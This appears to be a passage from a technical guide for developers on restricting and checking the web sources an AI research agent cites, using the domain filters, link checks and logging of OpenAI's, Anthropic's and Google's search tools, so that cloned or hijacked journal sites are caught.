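The documentation for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's search and browsing tools describes no check of a publisher's identity, but the tools let developers filter domains. The limits below come from OpenAI's *Web search*, Anthropic's *Server tools* and Google Cloud's *Google Search tool*, which covers a tool for building agents.

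| Provider | Allowed domains | Blocked domains | Using both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | The documentation's example does |
| Anthropic | Yes, no limit given | Yes, no limit given | Not in the same request |
| Google | Up to 20 | Up to 2,000 | Yes, and a block takes priority |

Developers on Google's platform can also use another company's search service, Exa, which accepts up to 1,200 allowed domains, according to Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search*. Even that is too few for a list covering tens of thousands of journals, so a developer with a list that long has to keep it in their own program and check addresses after the search. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* shows a results field that gives each source's domain, which makes this check easier.

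An allowlist entry that includes a path can work in a search tool but fail in a fetch tool. In Anthropic's search tool, a developer can allow `github.com/northmoor` and exclude GitHub's other accounts. Anthropic warns that an entry with a path never matches in its fetch tool, which compares only domains. The agent could therefore find the institute's repository through search but not open it with the fetch tool, unless the developer allowed all of `github.com`.

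Developers should also test their domain filters. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that blocked domains got through in 13 of 213 cases. This is one unconfirmed report, and a reply suggests mismatched host names could be the cause. An older version of Anthropic's fetch documentation warns that lookalike letters from other alphabets can bypass a filter, and recommends listing domains in plain letters where possible.

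#### Link checks

Some tools also check individual links, but for other purposes. Before ChatGPT opens a link automatically, OpenAI checks whether an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address. If it hasn't, the agent may try another site, or the user may see a warning that the link "isn't verified". The check makes it harder to leak private data inside an address. It can't detect impostors, because a cloned journal that the crawler has indexed will pass. OpenAI also says it doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

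Google's search tool has an optional setting that removes risky sites from the results. Google Cloud lists six confidence levels at which a developer can block a site, from "low" to "extremely high". Blocking at "low" should remove more bad sites, but also more legitimate ones. The setting is meant to block phishing, so it may not cover a journal clone that doesn't collect passwords.

#### Restricting where addresses come from

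Anthropic's fetch tool has a newer setting that could make an agent start from registry records. *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, describes `url_sources`, which controls which sources can supply the addresses Claude opens. A developer could write a registry lookup tool, make it the only tool allowed to supply addresses, and exclude addresses from web searches and fetched pages. Claude could then open only addresses supplied by the user or the lookup tool.

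This would suit a separate verification step better than a whole research run, because the agent couldn't follow a link from a search result. The lookup also has to run in the developer's own program, because addresses from Anthropic's connector for outside services don't count as permitted sources.

Developers can't combine Google Search with their own functions in one Gemini API request, according to Google Cloud, so a registry lookup needs a second request.

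### Costs, stored copies and outages

Comparing two domains takes almost no computation, and a registry lookup takes one request. Most of the cost comes from having the model read more pages. Anthropic charges for the text a fetch adds to the conversation, and estimates about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. One agent in Sharma and Suchdev's runs averaged 53 citations. Reading one extra page for each would add about 132,500 tokens, slightly more than one research paper. A lookup program that returns only its result avoids adding most of these tokens.

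A research agent can spend longer checking a page than a browser can. *PhreshPhish* left domain age and certificate checks out of its detectors because they would be too slow for real-time use, but an agent that spends several minutes on a report has time for them. It could compare domains for every page it opens and run the slower checks only on pages it intends to cite.

Storing registry records saves repeated lookups, but domains change hands, so the program should renew its stored results regularly. Stored pages can also be out of date. Google Cloud's *URL context* tool looks for a page in Google's index first and opens the live page only if the index doesn't have it. An agent could therefore pair last month's text with today's certificate check, even though the domain had changed hands in between. Anthropic's tool fetches a fresh copy with the setting `use_cache: false`. Because this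 is slower, Anthropic recommends it only for sources that change quickly or when the user asks for current content, but it would also be sensible for a page with signs of capture.

During a registry outage, the procedure returns UNVERIFIED, and the agent should try again before it finishes the report. Accepting pages during the outage would let impostors through, and rejecting them would remove nearly every journal article. The program must also distinguish a failed lookup from one that finds no record. Anthropic's fetch tool reports a failed fetch inside a response with a success status code, so a program that looks only at the status code could treat a failed check as a completed one.

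### What the citation should tell the reader

The wording of a citation should match the result of the check. For the groundwater survey, it could look like this:

| Result | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Accepted | "The Northmoor Institute found ...", with a link to `northmoor.example` |
| Unverified, domain not on the list | "A survey at `filehost.example`, which names the Northmoor Institute as its publisher, found ..." |
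| Unverified, registry unavailable | The same wording, plus "the registry didn't respond on 5 December" |
| Rejected | No citation, but a note at the end if the page was prominent in the search results |

As with software packages, the word "verified" is best avoided.

Too many warnings would also be a mistake. OpenAI argues that frequent false alarms train people to click through them. If the allowlist covers 80% of genuine pages, a report with 53 citations will contain about 11 unverified ones, and readers will soon ignore 11 identical warning symbols. Stating the doubt in the sentence that cites the source is less intrusive. If the conclusion depends on a claim, the agent should look for an accepted source for that claim before resorting to a label.

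Developers have to add the result of an authenticity check themselves, because neither OpenAI nor Google Cloud supplies a field for it. OpenAI requires developers to show citations as prominent, clickable links, and Google Cloud asks them to show sources both beside the text and in a combined list.

### After a source is exposed

People often discover a clone months after agents have started citing it. To find the affected answers, a developer needs a log of each page's final address, the record the program compared it with, the result, the time of retrieval and a copy of the text. The log should include pages the agent read but didn't cite, since these can also influence an answer. OpenAI's search tool can return the full list of addresses the model consulted. Anthropic's fetch tool lets a developer leave some fetched pages out of the response to save space, but this would remove part of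 the record.

When a new domain appears on a list such as the Hijacked Journal Checker, a program can search the log for it. The agent should then redo the research for each affected answer without the false page, because that page may have changed the conclusion or led the agent to search for different things. Deleting the citation alone wouldn't undo those effects. The developer should also tell anyone who received the old answer.

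When an impostor has captured a publisher's address, an article retrieved before the takeover is still genuine, but its link now leads readers to the impostor, so the citation should point to an archived copy. If the tool returned an older stored page, the retrieval time may not show whether the article is genuine, but the developer can compare the logged text with an archived copy from before the takeover.

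The developer should also find out why the program accepted the page. If a faulty index record put the clone's domain on the allowlist, the developer should check other entries from that index.
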